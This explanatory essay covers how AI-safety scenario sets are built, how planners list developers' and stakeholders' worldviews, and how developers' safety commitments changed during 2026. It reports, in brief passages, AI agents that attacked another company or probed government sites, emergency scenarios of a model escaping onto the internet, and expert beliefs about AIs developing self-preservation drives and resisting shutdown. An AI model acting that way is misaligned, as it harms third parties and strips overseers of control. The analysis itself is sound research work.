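# Scenario sets for AI safety: how they are built, what they cover, and how the choice of worldviews shapes the results

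## What scenario sets and worldviews are

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of how events might go and ask how a policy would fare in each. Armed forces, companies and governments have done this since the mid-twentieth century. More recently, planners have applied it to advanced AI. The UK Government Office for Science published its AI 2030 scenarios in 2023 and revised them in June 2026, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, published "Advanced AI: Possible Futures" in July 2025. Any scenario set depends on the beliefs its makers hold and the beliefs they give to the people in the stories.

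### Scenarios, forecasts and factors

A scenario is a description of a possible course of events, written to help people prepare for it rather than to predict it. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener give the classic account in the Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. In their account, analysts follow events in some detail to get a feeling for the branching points, where someone's choice changes what happens next.

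Many writers use "scenario" more loosely, to mean only an end state, such as one dominant AI company and weak regulation. This leaves out how the end state came about. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), which describes a program that generates scenarios automatically, points out that many different chains of events can lead to the same end state. A government that wants to influence an outcome needs to know the chain of events, because its chances to act occur along the way.

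A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Take an invented one: "There is a 40% chance that an AI system will be able to do a junior programmer's whole job by the end of 2030." In January 2031 anybody can check how that turned out, and a forecaster who makes many such claims builds up a track record. Compare the three futures that the economist Anton Korinek wrote for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does as well as people or better on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Katzke, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, lists them as business as usual, AGI in about twenty years and AGI in about five. Writing down the five-year future commits nobody to a view of its odds. A finance ministry can work out what it would do about tax revenue in that case, and the exercise has not failed if AGI takes fifty years. (Each of Korinek's futures is still an outline,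 until somebody writes the events that lead up to it.)

A scenario set is a small, fixed group of scenarios that planners intend to use together. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) gives two to eight as the usual number. Giving a decision-maker only one scenario is risky because they may well read it as a prediction. Kahn and Wiener also concede that scenarios may be of little or no help with possibilities they leave out, and a single scenario leaves out nearly all of them.

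The scenarios in a set differ in the values they give to certain factors. A factor is a matter that is both important and uncertain; other writers call it a parameter, a driver, an axis or a critical uncertainty. RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, has planners rank candidate factors on both importance and uncertainty. An important event that is bound to happen belongs in every scenario, so it cannot distinguish one from another. Wack (1985), who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, illustrates this in *Scenarios* with monsoon rain. Once heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, the flood is certain to reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later.

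Katzke names the time until transformative AI, the shape of take-off and the difficulty of alignment as common factors in AI scenarios. Take-off is a rapid acceleration of AI capability, usually because AI automates AI research. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developer intends. Some factors are quantities, such as the number of years until transformative AI, while others are categories, such as the technical approach that leads to it. A factor can also be fixed for one actor and a choice for another. For example, a small start-up has to take as given whether international safety standards exist, while a large government can try to bring them about.

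Planners get scenarios by combining values of several factors. Anthropic, the AI company, has written about optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how hard AI safety will turn out to be. Katzke crosses those with Korinek's three timelines and gets nine combinations:

| | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy (optimistic) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
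| Intermediate | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Safety is very hard (pessimistic) | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The grid is useful because factors interact. A cautious person asked only about timing might prefer that AGI arrive in twenty years rather than five. But if alignment is easy and AGI would do a great deal of good, the same person might want it sooner and rank combination 3 above combination 2. Someone who studied the two factors separately would miss this.

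A worldview is a connected group of beliefs about how AI will develop, how dangerous it is and what should be done. For example, a person who expects an early take-off and thinks alignment is hard will usually also want strong controls on developers (the organisations that build the most advanced systems). If that person came to think alignment was easy, they would probably want those controls less. Wack found the same link between beliefs in heavy industry during a sabbatical in Japan, where he saw that Nippon Steel and the French steelmaker Usinor behaved differently because they understood the steel market differently, and that each acted rationally given what it believed.

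### Where the practice came from

Kahn developed the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) dates RAND's first use to the 1950s, while Gruetzemacher and Paradice date it to the 1960s. Kahn's scenarios for the US Air Force traced alternative paths to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), he attached no probabilities to them because he offered them only as hypotheses. Shell brought the practice into business in the early 1970s, and its top managers had already worked through a scenario in which oil supply was disrupted when the 1973 embargo began. Climate researchers later used scenarios to describe alternative paths for emissions, and companies in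 some countries now have to report how they would fare under different degrees of warming.

### What makes a scenario good

Abdelwahed and colleagues collect four criteria for a single scenario from the planning literature, and a fifth for the set.

A scenario is plausible if it could happen, regardless of how likely it is. Planners in this tradition treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible. Kahn and Wiener valued plausibility but warned planners not to consider only the most plausible cases, because history regularly produces events that observers would have called implausible beforehand.

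A scenario is internally consistent if all its parts can be true together. In a simplified version of Shell's exercise, Abdelwahed and colleagues rule out any story in which a cartel of oil producers breaks up while its embargo stays in force, because only a united cartel can enforce one. An AI scenario would have a similar problem if a developer with no serious rivals skipped its safety tests for fear that a rival would overtake it. That combination needs an explanation, such as the developer being wrong about its rivals.

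A scenario is relevant to an organisation if it bears on a decision the organisation has to make. For example, a shortage of advanced chips matters a great deal to an office that controls chip exports but little to a schools inspectorate.

A scenario is challenging if it contradicts what the organisation expects. This criterion conflicts with plausibility, because the future that would challenge managers most is often one they refuse to believe in. Wack dealt with this at Shell by including one "surprise-free" scenario, taken almost whole from the company's old planning system. He thought such a future rarely happened, but included it because managers would reject the whole set if they found nothing familiar in it.

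The set as a whole should be differentiated, meaning that its scenarios differ in structure rather than varying one base case. Wack complained about sets in which oil cost $20 a barrel in one scenario and $40 in the next. Three AI scenarios that differed only in whether AGI arrived in 2029, 2031 or 2033 would have the same fault.

The five criteria are useful for throwing out bad scenarios, but meeting them does not show that a set will help anyone make a decision. Wack's early sets at Shell covered a wide span of futures and each scenario was consistent, yet top management could not use them. Lists of criteria also vary. One study of climate reports by 24 large Australian companies, described by Chermack and colleagues, judged scenarios on transparency, creativity and comparability as well. Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) note in *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* that there is little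 research on how to ensure a scenario's quality.

### Why AI safety researchers turned to scenarios

Katzke's argument for scenario planning, written for Convergence Analysis, begins with the weaknesses of alternatives such as asking AI experts what is coming. Experts disagree widely, and Grace and colleagues note about their own large survey that when answers differ this much, only a few can be close to the truth. Averaging the answers doesn't solve the problem, because they change with the wording of the question.

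Skilled forecasters cannot apply their standard technique to the largest questions about AI. The technique is to find a reference class, a group of similar past events, and start from how often the outcome occurred in that group. To forecast whether a large construction project will finish on time, for example, they can check how many of a few hundred earlier projects did. No such group exists for forecasting whether a civilisation will survive building transformative AI, because we know of no earlier civilisations that built it.

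Katzke supports this with results from a tournament on AI progress that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in 2019. One analysis found that its predictions "narrowly" beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic looked at a different set of AI questions and thought the site had done better, though they agreed that AI questions are harder than most. Katzke gives the score on yes-or-no questions as 0.207. This is a Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25, so the forecasters showed some skill, but not much.

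The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting track records, debated existential risks for months, with incentives to persuade each other. The two groups did not converge on the AI questions. The experts still gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and the institute could not explain why.

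Katzke argues that if neither group can supply a reliable estimate, planners should evaluate strategies across several plausible futures instead of planning for only one. This seems to be a good reason to use scenarios but a much weaker reason to stop forecasting, and Katzke does not claim otherwise. Ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in some and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are likelier, and the forecasters could not answer that question well. Katzke therefore presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting that helps identify questions worth forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), in turn, advises using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates.

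Koessler and Schuett (2023) had already made a similar recommendation to AI companies in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*. They reviewed risk assessment techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and included scenario analysis among those that a company building AGI could use. They suggested that companies combine driving forces, such as the number of competitors, the release of models as open source and relations between the US and China, and discuss what risks each combination would create. They also proposed emergency scenarios: a model leaks, it "escapes" onto the internet, or tests reveal that it is highly aware of its own situation.

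They only "recommended" scenario analysis, but "strongly recommended" the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, which are mostly forecasts. They found little evidence that scenarios written this way come true. They also warned that scenario analysis offers no guidance on which driving forces to choose, so the outcome depends largely on what the participants know. People who took up scenarios to get away from unreliable experts therefore still rely on experts to decide which futures are worth writing down, though no longer to name probabilities.

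### Worldviews in the set and worldviews of its makers

Worldviews come into a scenario set in two places, which are easy to confuse.

The beliefs of the people in a scenario are part of its content. For example, a writer might suppose that a developer's leaders release a system early because they believe that alignment is easy and that a rival is six months behind. The writer need not share these beliefs or even think them sensible. Kahn and Wiener make this point about war scenarios, arguing that a planner should allow for a realistic amount of paranoia in the decision-makers portrayed, because real decision-makers are sometimes paranoid.

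Shell's work on oil shows the value of examining such beliefs carefully. Wack's team considered what each oil-producing country's government wanted. Iran's reserves were going to run down, so it would try to raise prices and might curb production. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had reason to leave oil in the ground. In one of the 1972 scenarios, producers instead pumped as much as the consuming countries asked for. Wack dismissed this assumption as projecting the consumers' values onto the producers, but the team included the scenario to show managers how much would have to go right for business to continue as usual.

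The makers of a scenario set also have worldviews, and they decide what counts as plausible. Kahn and Wiener wrote in their text for the Hudson Institute that, to seem plausible, a scenario must match how analysts or policy-makers believe people behave. An AI researcher who thinks take-off is impossible will exclude it, so no character in the set will face it, however varied the characters' beliefs are. The makers' beliefs also limit which worldviews the characters hold. A team that cannot imagine an intelligent person thinking AI risk is negligible, or overwhelming, will leave that person out or write a caricature.

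Those who commission a set can have the same effect. Chermack and colleagues recount what happened at NASA's Johnson Space Center after a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the leadership wrote three futures that took account of the growth of commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote alternatives of their own, in which the centre's traditional role continued. (One of the rejected ideas, that the centre should link NASA with commercial and international partners, did gain ground there later.)

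The makers of a scenario set can shape its results through what they leave out of the model, even when they are unbiased and a program generates the scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues designed their program partly to avoid the biases of expert workshops, and it returns one scenario for every outcome that its model allows within a fixed number of events. They ran it on shipping through the Panama Canal, starting from the situation in January 2021. It correctly included an outcome in which shipping lines divert from the canal, but the ships went via the Strait of Magellan. When drought restricted the canal, the shipping company Maersk moved one service's cargo across Panama by rail from January 2024. The researchers had not put a railway in the model, so no scenario could have included rail transport, whatever goals and beliefs they gave the shipping lines.

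## Listing the worldviews of developers and stakeholders

Planners who want their scenarios to include people with different beliefs need a list of those beliefs that is short enough to use. Researchers have drawn up such lists in four ways. Some begin with a theory about what kinds of people there are. Some read what the rival camps publish. Some survey experts and look for answers that tend to go together. Others take the questions on which experts disagree and work out which people would give which answers. Each method leaves out different people.

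### Types fixed in advance

Diamond (2025), in *PRISM*, gives the most precise-looking list. PRISM is a method for getting an AI system to weigh conflicting human values. Diamond starts from six systems in the brain and derives seven "vantage points", which he hypothesises cover the whole of human moral thinking. They run from survival, which is about bodily safety, to "nondual", in which a person no longer distinguishes self from others. In an appendix he describes three worldviews about AI as mixtures of the seven:

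| Vantage point | Accelerationist | "Doomer" | Near-term harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Emotional | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| Social | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Rational | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Pluralistic | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Narrative-integrated | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Nondual | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accelerationists think the benefits of fast progress far outweigh the risks. "Doomers" think catastrophe is nearly certain unless somebody takes tight control of AI or carries out a "pivotal act", one drastic step that halts unaligned systems. The near-term camp wants regulation now because AI already spreads bias and misinformation and displaces workers.

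Diamond supports each weight with a sentence of reasoning and no data, so it is hard to say why the accelerationist is 40% rational and not 30%. Diamond also calls the accelerationist's survival weight low, although it ties for second among that worldview's seven weights and is twice the near-term camp's. The accelerationist and the doomer disagree most about whether AI will kill everyone, yet their weights are the closest of any pair on the list. Turning one set into the other would mean moving 25 percentage points of weight, compared with 30 to turn either into the near-term camp's.

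That makes some sense, since the accelerationist and the doomer both think about the distant future and like abstract argument. But the weights only describe what a person pays attention to. No vantage point includes a belief about how likely advanced AI is to turn on people, which is the main thing the two disagree about.

Cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas proposed, at least makes predictions that researchers can check. It sorts ways of life on two scales, as Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, explain. "Group" is how far a person belongs to bounded groups that make choices for their members. "Grid" is how far outside rules and roles limit what the person may do. Crossing the two gives four types:

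| Type | Group | Grid | Tends to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | High | High | Threats to social order, such as crime |
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Concentrated power and irreversible catastrophe |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Limits on free bargaining, such as business regulation |
| Fatalist | Low | High | Theorists have said little |

Marris and colleagues tested the theory with a questionnaire in Norfolk, England. People rated statements typical of each type and then judged thirteen risks, from nuclear power to mugging. The researchers had written down 25 predictions about which type would fear what, and 18 of them held. For example, people with egalitarian views worried about nuclear power, and people with hierarchist views about mugging and terrorism. Four predictions came out backwards. Theorists had expected individualists to dread war, because it ruins trade, but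 individualist views went with less concern about it. The researchers suspected that respondents had the distant war in the Balkans in mind. (A survey about the risks of "AI" has the same difficulty, as one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of an autonomous weapon.)

The four types had small effects, accounting for at most 14% of the variation in how people judged the risks. Features of the risk itself, such as whether people choose to take it, accounted for as much as 50%.

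Sorting individuals into types worked even less well. Only 21 of 129 people met the initial rule, which required a score well above average on one type and below average on the other three. The researchers needed people of each type for focus groups, so they loosened the rule twice, but even then only 59 people (46%) fitted a single type. But Karl Dake, who wrote the questionnaire, never meant it for classifying individuals. In the focus groups, the people who did fit a type talked much as the theory predicts.

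Part of the trouble may come from assuming that each person has one type. According to *Forms of social relationships in distinct cultural settings* (2016), the types are not personality types, and people can follow different ones in different parts of their lives. The founder of an AI company might be an individualist about business regulation and a hierarchist about who may see military secrets. A scenario writer who treats that founder as an individualist on every issue will get some of the founder's decisions wrong. The same caution applies to simpler pairs, such as Robert Costanza's technological optimist and sceptic, which the next section discusses.

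### Camps read out of texts

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three camps in the argument over AI risk, using one text for each. The texts were *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for people who fear extinction; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, for accelerationists; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), for scholars who criticise AI's present harms. They examined each text for what future its author hopes for or fears, who wins and who loses, what part science and technology play, and how much people can still change.

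The answers contain more detail than a column of percentages, enough for a scenario writer to create believable characters. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and calls for an international "off switch". Andreessen thinks everything good comes from growth, trusts markets to spread the gains and sees regulators as one of the obstacles. DAIR wants the communities that technology affects to take part in research from the start and be paid for it, and it considers refusing to build a harmful system a good outcome.

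Oldenburg and Papyshev also conclude that all three camps are determinists, because each thinks the future is settled unless people adopt its own remedy. This seems too strong, at least for DAIR, which openly rejects the idea that AI's course is inevitable. Almost anyone who campaigns for a policy believes a warning like "inequality will get worse unless we act", and it would be strange to call them all determinists.

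Planners cannot use the study to determine how many camps there are, because its authors picked the three before they began to read. They acknowledge this and leave a full taxonomy to later research. Relying on one text per camp also makes each camp look more unanimous than it is. None of the three texts comes from a company that builds frontier systems, which is a serious gap in a list meant to include developers. Reading more widely helps reveal disagreement. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, in which stakeholder groups described the problem in different and often conflicting ways.

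*Why They Disagree* (2025) lists chains of argument rather than camps, with the number of speakers who put each one forward. Six speakers argued, in some version, that people grow complacent because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. One speaker attributed talk of extinction to male anxiety about status. Another chain ends in the conclusion that extinction through AI would be less bad than extinction through a biological disaster, because the biological disaster would kill everything on Earth and leave too little time for anything more meaningful to evolve. MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR seem unlikely to accept that conclusion, so a list of those three camps would omit it. A list of arguments includes it, but does not by itself show which arguments the same person holds, which is needed to give a character a worldview.

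### Clusters in survey answers

A survey can show which beliefs go together, if enough people answer it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. The 111 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety from the interviews, then reworded the top nine.

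Field drew a network of the most strongly correlated statements, linking two if their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. The network showed two groups of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents with "tool" beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about alignment research.

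The published results don't show that these two bundles of statements reflect two kinds of expert. Field reports no procedure for sorting people into groups, and the network links statements to each other. The same two bundles would appear if experts differed only in how worried they were, on a single scale with most of them near the middle. The more worried would lean towards the "agent" statements and the less worried towards the "tool" statements, without any gap between the two groups.

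The average answers also don't show whether respondents fall into separate camps. On whether future AIs will be mere tools, for instance, the mean was 3.06 and the standard deviation 1.07. Those figures could come from one group clustered in the middle or from two moderate camps, one answering 2 and the other 4.

According to Field, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both and can't be assigned to just one of the two worldviews. Their position is sensible, since people can exaggerate a risk that still deserves serious work.

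The links between beliefs are also fairly weak. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some of the groups are also tiny. The safety researchers disagreed most strongly that people can always turn AIs off, but their average on each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh, allowing for rounding, which suggests that the group had only seven people. With groups this small, a different choice of experts could change the findings, a problem discussed in a later section.

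The choice of statements also limits the result. Of the respondents, 57% agreed with one of the nine statements, that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own welfare, but this belief hardly correlated with the others and so is not part of either worldview. None of the statements covers people misusing AI or the power of AI companies. Respondents raised both in free-text answers, and one thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

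Researchers can choose the number of groups by fitting models with two groups, then three, then four, and comparing how well each describes the survey answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses data on US adults to examine how many distinct classes of opinion there are about AI's risks and benefits. The same approach would suit a survey of developers' staff, if enough of them responded.

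### Points of dispute

RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, starts with disagreements and then turns to the people who disagree. It names three "cruxes", its term for specific empirical questions on which different answers lead to different expectations about when AGI will arrive.

The capability crux is whether current AI architectures will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or whether AGI needs something fundamentally new. The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy. The take-off crux is how fast capabilities would improve after AI matched people at key cognitive tasks, and whether anyone outside the developer would notice in time to respond. The review distinguishes three positions on take-off: improvement might be gradual and visible, it might be very rapid and happen inside a developer before it affected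 the wider economy, or bottlenecks such as hardware might hold it back for a decade or more.

The review then describes three archetypes. Scaling maximalists expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, mostly from larger versions of existing systems. The review's example is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough. The more hopeful expect AGI from the mid-2030s, and the more sceptical expect it in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may agree that AGI is near, but they expect regulation, slow-moving organisations and the need for physical infrastructure to delay its effects until the 2040s or beyond.

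The advantage of this list over the others is that the review states what evidence should move people from one worldview to another. For example, the scaling maximalists' view would gain support if models that cost $10 billion or more to train coped well with tasks unlike anything they had seen, and lose support if those models stayed brittle. A planner who keeps the list up to date therefore knows what to look for. PRISM's weights and the four cultural types come with no criteria for when to revise them.

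Still, the archetypes cover only some combinations of positions on the cruxes. Two broad positions on capability, two on diffusion and three on take-off make twelve combinations, but the review's summary table has four rows. Some of the missing combinations are views an expert could easily hold. For example, she might think that present methods will stall, but that capabilities will rise sharply within months once somebody finds the right new method. The table has no row for this view, because the review treats take-off as a premature question for anyone who doubts deep learning that much. The omission matters because this expert would want governments to watch small research groups with unusual ideas, while a scaling maximalist would want them to watch the biggest training runs.

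The cruxes also leave out how hard alignment is and who ought to control AI. This is a minor omission in a study of forecasts, but a planner who uses the review's archetypes as a list of worldviews will miss both questions. The review points out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently because their goals or constraints differ.

### A developer's account of its own uncertainty

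Developers also publish their beliefs. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also describes what the company would do if it turned out to be wrong. In its optimistic case, existing training techniques are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main remaining dangers are misuse and social disruption. Anthropic would then consider shifting its effort towards helping policymakers address them. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and the company would try to find safe training methods and spread them. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then collect the evidence for this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could stop anyone from building such systems.

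These three cases describe one developer's uncertainty about one question, not three kinds of developer. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to them, and its worldview lies in how it proposes to act under that uncertainty. It warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and concludes that people should assume they may be in the pessimistic one until they have enough evidence to the contrary. Another company could accept the same three cases and make the opposite assumption. Neither company would fit easily into a list that sorts developers into "optimists" and "pessimists".

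The statement also contains a position missing from the study of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. Anthropic argues that serious safety research needs the largest models, because some dangers may only appear in systems near human level. On this view, even a company that fears catastrophe has a reason to build such systems.

### One question for every list

Should a developer publish the weights of its best model? Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back.

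Sensible people could give a variety of answers. One might say yes, because restrictions slow down useful work, and another yes, because otherwise a few companies will control the technology. A third might say no, because criminals would use the model, and a fourth no, because the model itself might turn out to be dangerous. Others would run tests before deciding, or would prefer that nobody had built it. The table shows which answers fit each list and gives one that doesn't:

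| List | Answers that fit | An answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond's three worldviews | Publish, to speed up progress. Withhold, because advanced AI could kill everyone. | Publish, because a single company in control of a very powerful AI is the greater threat to survival. |
| Cultural theory's four types | Publish, because regulators shouldn't interfere. Publish, to break up concentrated power. Let the authorities decide. | Withhold, because this particular model could help someone make a pathogen. |
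| Oldenburg and Papyshev's three camps | Withhold, and stop building. Publish, because caution holds back growth. Ask the communities it would affect. | Build it, test it and publish it if it passes. |
| Field's two clusters | Publish, because AI is only a tool. Withhold, because people may lose control of it. | Withhold, because criminals would use the tool. |
| RAND's three archetypes | Settle the matter now, because AGI is near. Wait, because its effects are far off. | Publish, because otherwise a few companies will control the technology. |
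| Anthropic's three cases | Guard against misuse. Find out more first. Don't build it. | Withhold, because the company sells access to the model. |

The answer about the pathogen doesn't fit into cultural theory because it depends on a fact about one model. A hierarchist and an egalitarian could read the same test results and agree, or two hierarchists could read them and disagree. The two clusters have a different problem, which is that an expert may agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs" while thinking of a model on the company's own servers, and oppose publication because nobody could turn off the copies.

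These gaps are not hard to fix once noticed. A team can start from its own policy question, write down the reasons people give on each side, and check that every reason has a place on the list. This makes the list less general, but planners seldom need a general one.

### Whether developers keep their worldviews

A scenario set that gives a developer one worldview assumes that the developer will hold it throughout the scenario. Anthropic's record shows how risky this assumption is. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026, it rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer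 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Six months later, developers were pausing training anyway. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks after finding that its own agents had probably attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. That month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused again, this time on its latest models, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

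Between those pauses, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, the news agency ANI reported in September (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not agree, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing his own company's delay of a model, according to an ETV Bharat report that month (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

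The public record fits several explanations of Anthropic's conduct over the year, and more than one may be true. Its leaders may have become less worried in February and more worried again by August. Or they may have thought all along that slowing down makes everyone safer if all developers do it, but achieves little if one does it alone. That belief would give them reason both to drop a promise to stop alone and to ask for a slowdown that covers everybody. A less flattering possibility is that the company didn't want to lose business.

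In *Anthropic*, a critical note on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak objects that the statement never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster. He argues that a claim to resist such pressure needs a long justification. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure seem to believe that transformative AI is close, but RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, notes that they may spend because it would be disastrous if a competitor got there first. Actions are better evidence of belief than words because they take more commitment, but competition can push companies with quite different beliefs into the same action.

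Planners therefore do better to keep three separate, dated entries for each developer: what it says, what its leaders probably believe (marked as a guess), and what it does and on what condition, for example "pauses if it has a clear lead" or "pauses after a serious incident". For many scenarios the condition matters most, because a writer can vary the size of a company's lead between scenarios and see what the company would do in each.

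The entries can group the same companies differently. Anthropic and OpenAI belong together, and Meta separately, based on what their leaders said in September 2026 about slowing the whole industry. But all three belong together based on whether they had held back some of their own work that year for safety or security.

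## Setting a developer's beliefs against how the world turns out

A developer that acts on its beliefs about AI may turn out to be wrong, and planners can set out the consequences in a payoff table. Each row is a course of action, each column is a possible state of the world, and each cell records how well that action goes in that state. A developer's beliefs determine its row through the action they lead to, so two companies that disagree about alignment but release their models in the same way belong in the same row.

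### Four environmental futures

In *Visions of Alternative (Unpredictable) Futures and Their Use in Policy Analysis*, the ecological economist Costanza (2000) drew up a two-by-two table. The rows are the policies of two camps. Technological optimists assume that technical progress will solve every problem growth creates, so they favour free competition and expansion. Technological sceptics doubt this and put the community first. One column assumes the optimists are right, and the other assumes the sceptics are. Who is right depends mostly on whether resources, above all cheap energy, are unlimited.

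| | Optimists are right | Sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist policy | "Star Trek" (+2.5) | "Mad Max" (−8.1) |
| Sceptic policy | "Big Government" (+1.0) | "Ecotopia" (+5.8) |

Each cell has a short history, told from the year 2100. In "Star Trek", scientists perfect a form of nuclear fusion in 2012, and about half of humanity's 40 billion people end up living in space. In "Mad Max", oil production peaks in 2012, nothing cheap replaces it, and corporations fight over what is left. In "Big Government", people also have fusion, but cautious regulators slow it down and governments prefer equality to growth. In "Ecotopia", heavy taxes on the use of natural resources lead people to live in villages of about 200, and most work 20 hours a week or less.

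The numbers come from a survey in which Costanza presented the histories to 418 people, mostly audiences at lectures in the United States and Sweden, and asked how desirable they would find each world on a scale from −10 to +10. He calls the survey preliminary and nonscientific. Swedes rated Big Government higher than Americans did (2.3 against 0.5), and men rated Star Trek higher than women did (3.7 against 1.9), but both Americans and Swedes rated Mad Max far below the other worlds.

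Costanza then applies maximin, a rule for choosing when nobody knows the probabilities. The chooser takes the action whose worst result is best. The worst result of the optimist policy is Mad Max, at −8.1, and the worst result of the sceptic policy is Big Government, at +1.0, so by this rule society should follow the sceptics. The statistician Abraham Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's work on games, according to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*. The chooser acts as if nature were an opponent who will pick the most harmful state.

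This answer assumes that society has only one try, knows nothing about the odds and ought to avoid risk. With these ratings, though, the sceptic policy does well even without maximin. Someone who went by average results would need to be about 90% sure that the optimists were right before preferring the optimist policy.

The ratings are less reliable, because they depend on the details of the stories. Mad Max includes an epidemic of airborne Ebola that kills more than two billion people. Famine and war have already weakened the population, but it is hard to see why expensive oil would cause an epidemic that large. Respondents who dreaded the epidemic still lowered the optimist policy's score.

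Costanza also has an argument that does not depend on the ratings. A society that followed the sceptics' policy could switch to the optimists' if somebody invented cheap fusion, but a society in Mad Max could no longer build Ecotopia. This seems the better reason for caution, since it also applies to people who are willing to put odds on the two columns.

### Mismatches in climate models

In the 1990s, researchers at the Dutch institute RIVM filled in tables like this with computer models instead of surveys. Their main model, TARGETS, simulated the world's population, health, economy, energy, food, water and climate. In *Uncertainties in perspective*, Rotmans and de Vries (1997) crossed a "world view", an account of how nature and people work, with a "management style", the policy that suits a given world view. Each has three versions taken from cultural theory: hierarchist, egalitarian and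 individualist. A run is a "utopia" if the world works as the policy-makers believe and a "dystopia" if it doesn't, so the nine combinations give three utopias and six dystopias.

In *The Battle of Perspectives*, Janssen (1995) built a much smaller model at the same institute, and its results are easier to trace. He varied a few parameters of the economy and the climate to represent each world view. If individualists are right, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 0.5°C, and warming of 3°C costs nothing. If hierarchists are right, the figures are 2.5°C and 1.3% of economic output, and if egalitarians are right, they are 5.5°C and 32%.

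For the management styles, he wrote simple rules. Egalitarians phase out fossil fuels quickly whatever happens. Hierarchists speed up the transition as the temperature passes certain thresholds. Individualists wait until climate damage exceeds about 1% of output. The table gives his main results for the following century, when nobody changes policy:

| Policy | Egalitarians are right | Hierarchists are right | Individualists are right |
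|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1°C of warming, growth of about 1% a year | Warming levels off, slow growth | Slow growth for no benefit |
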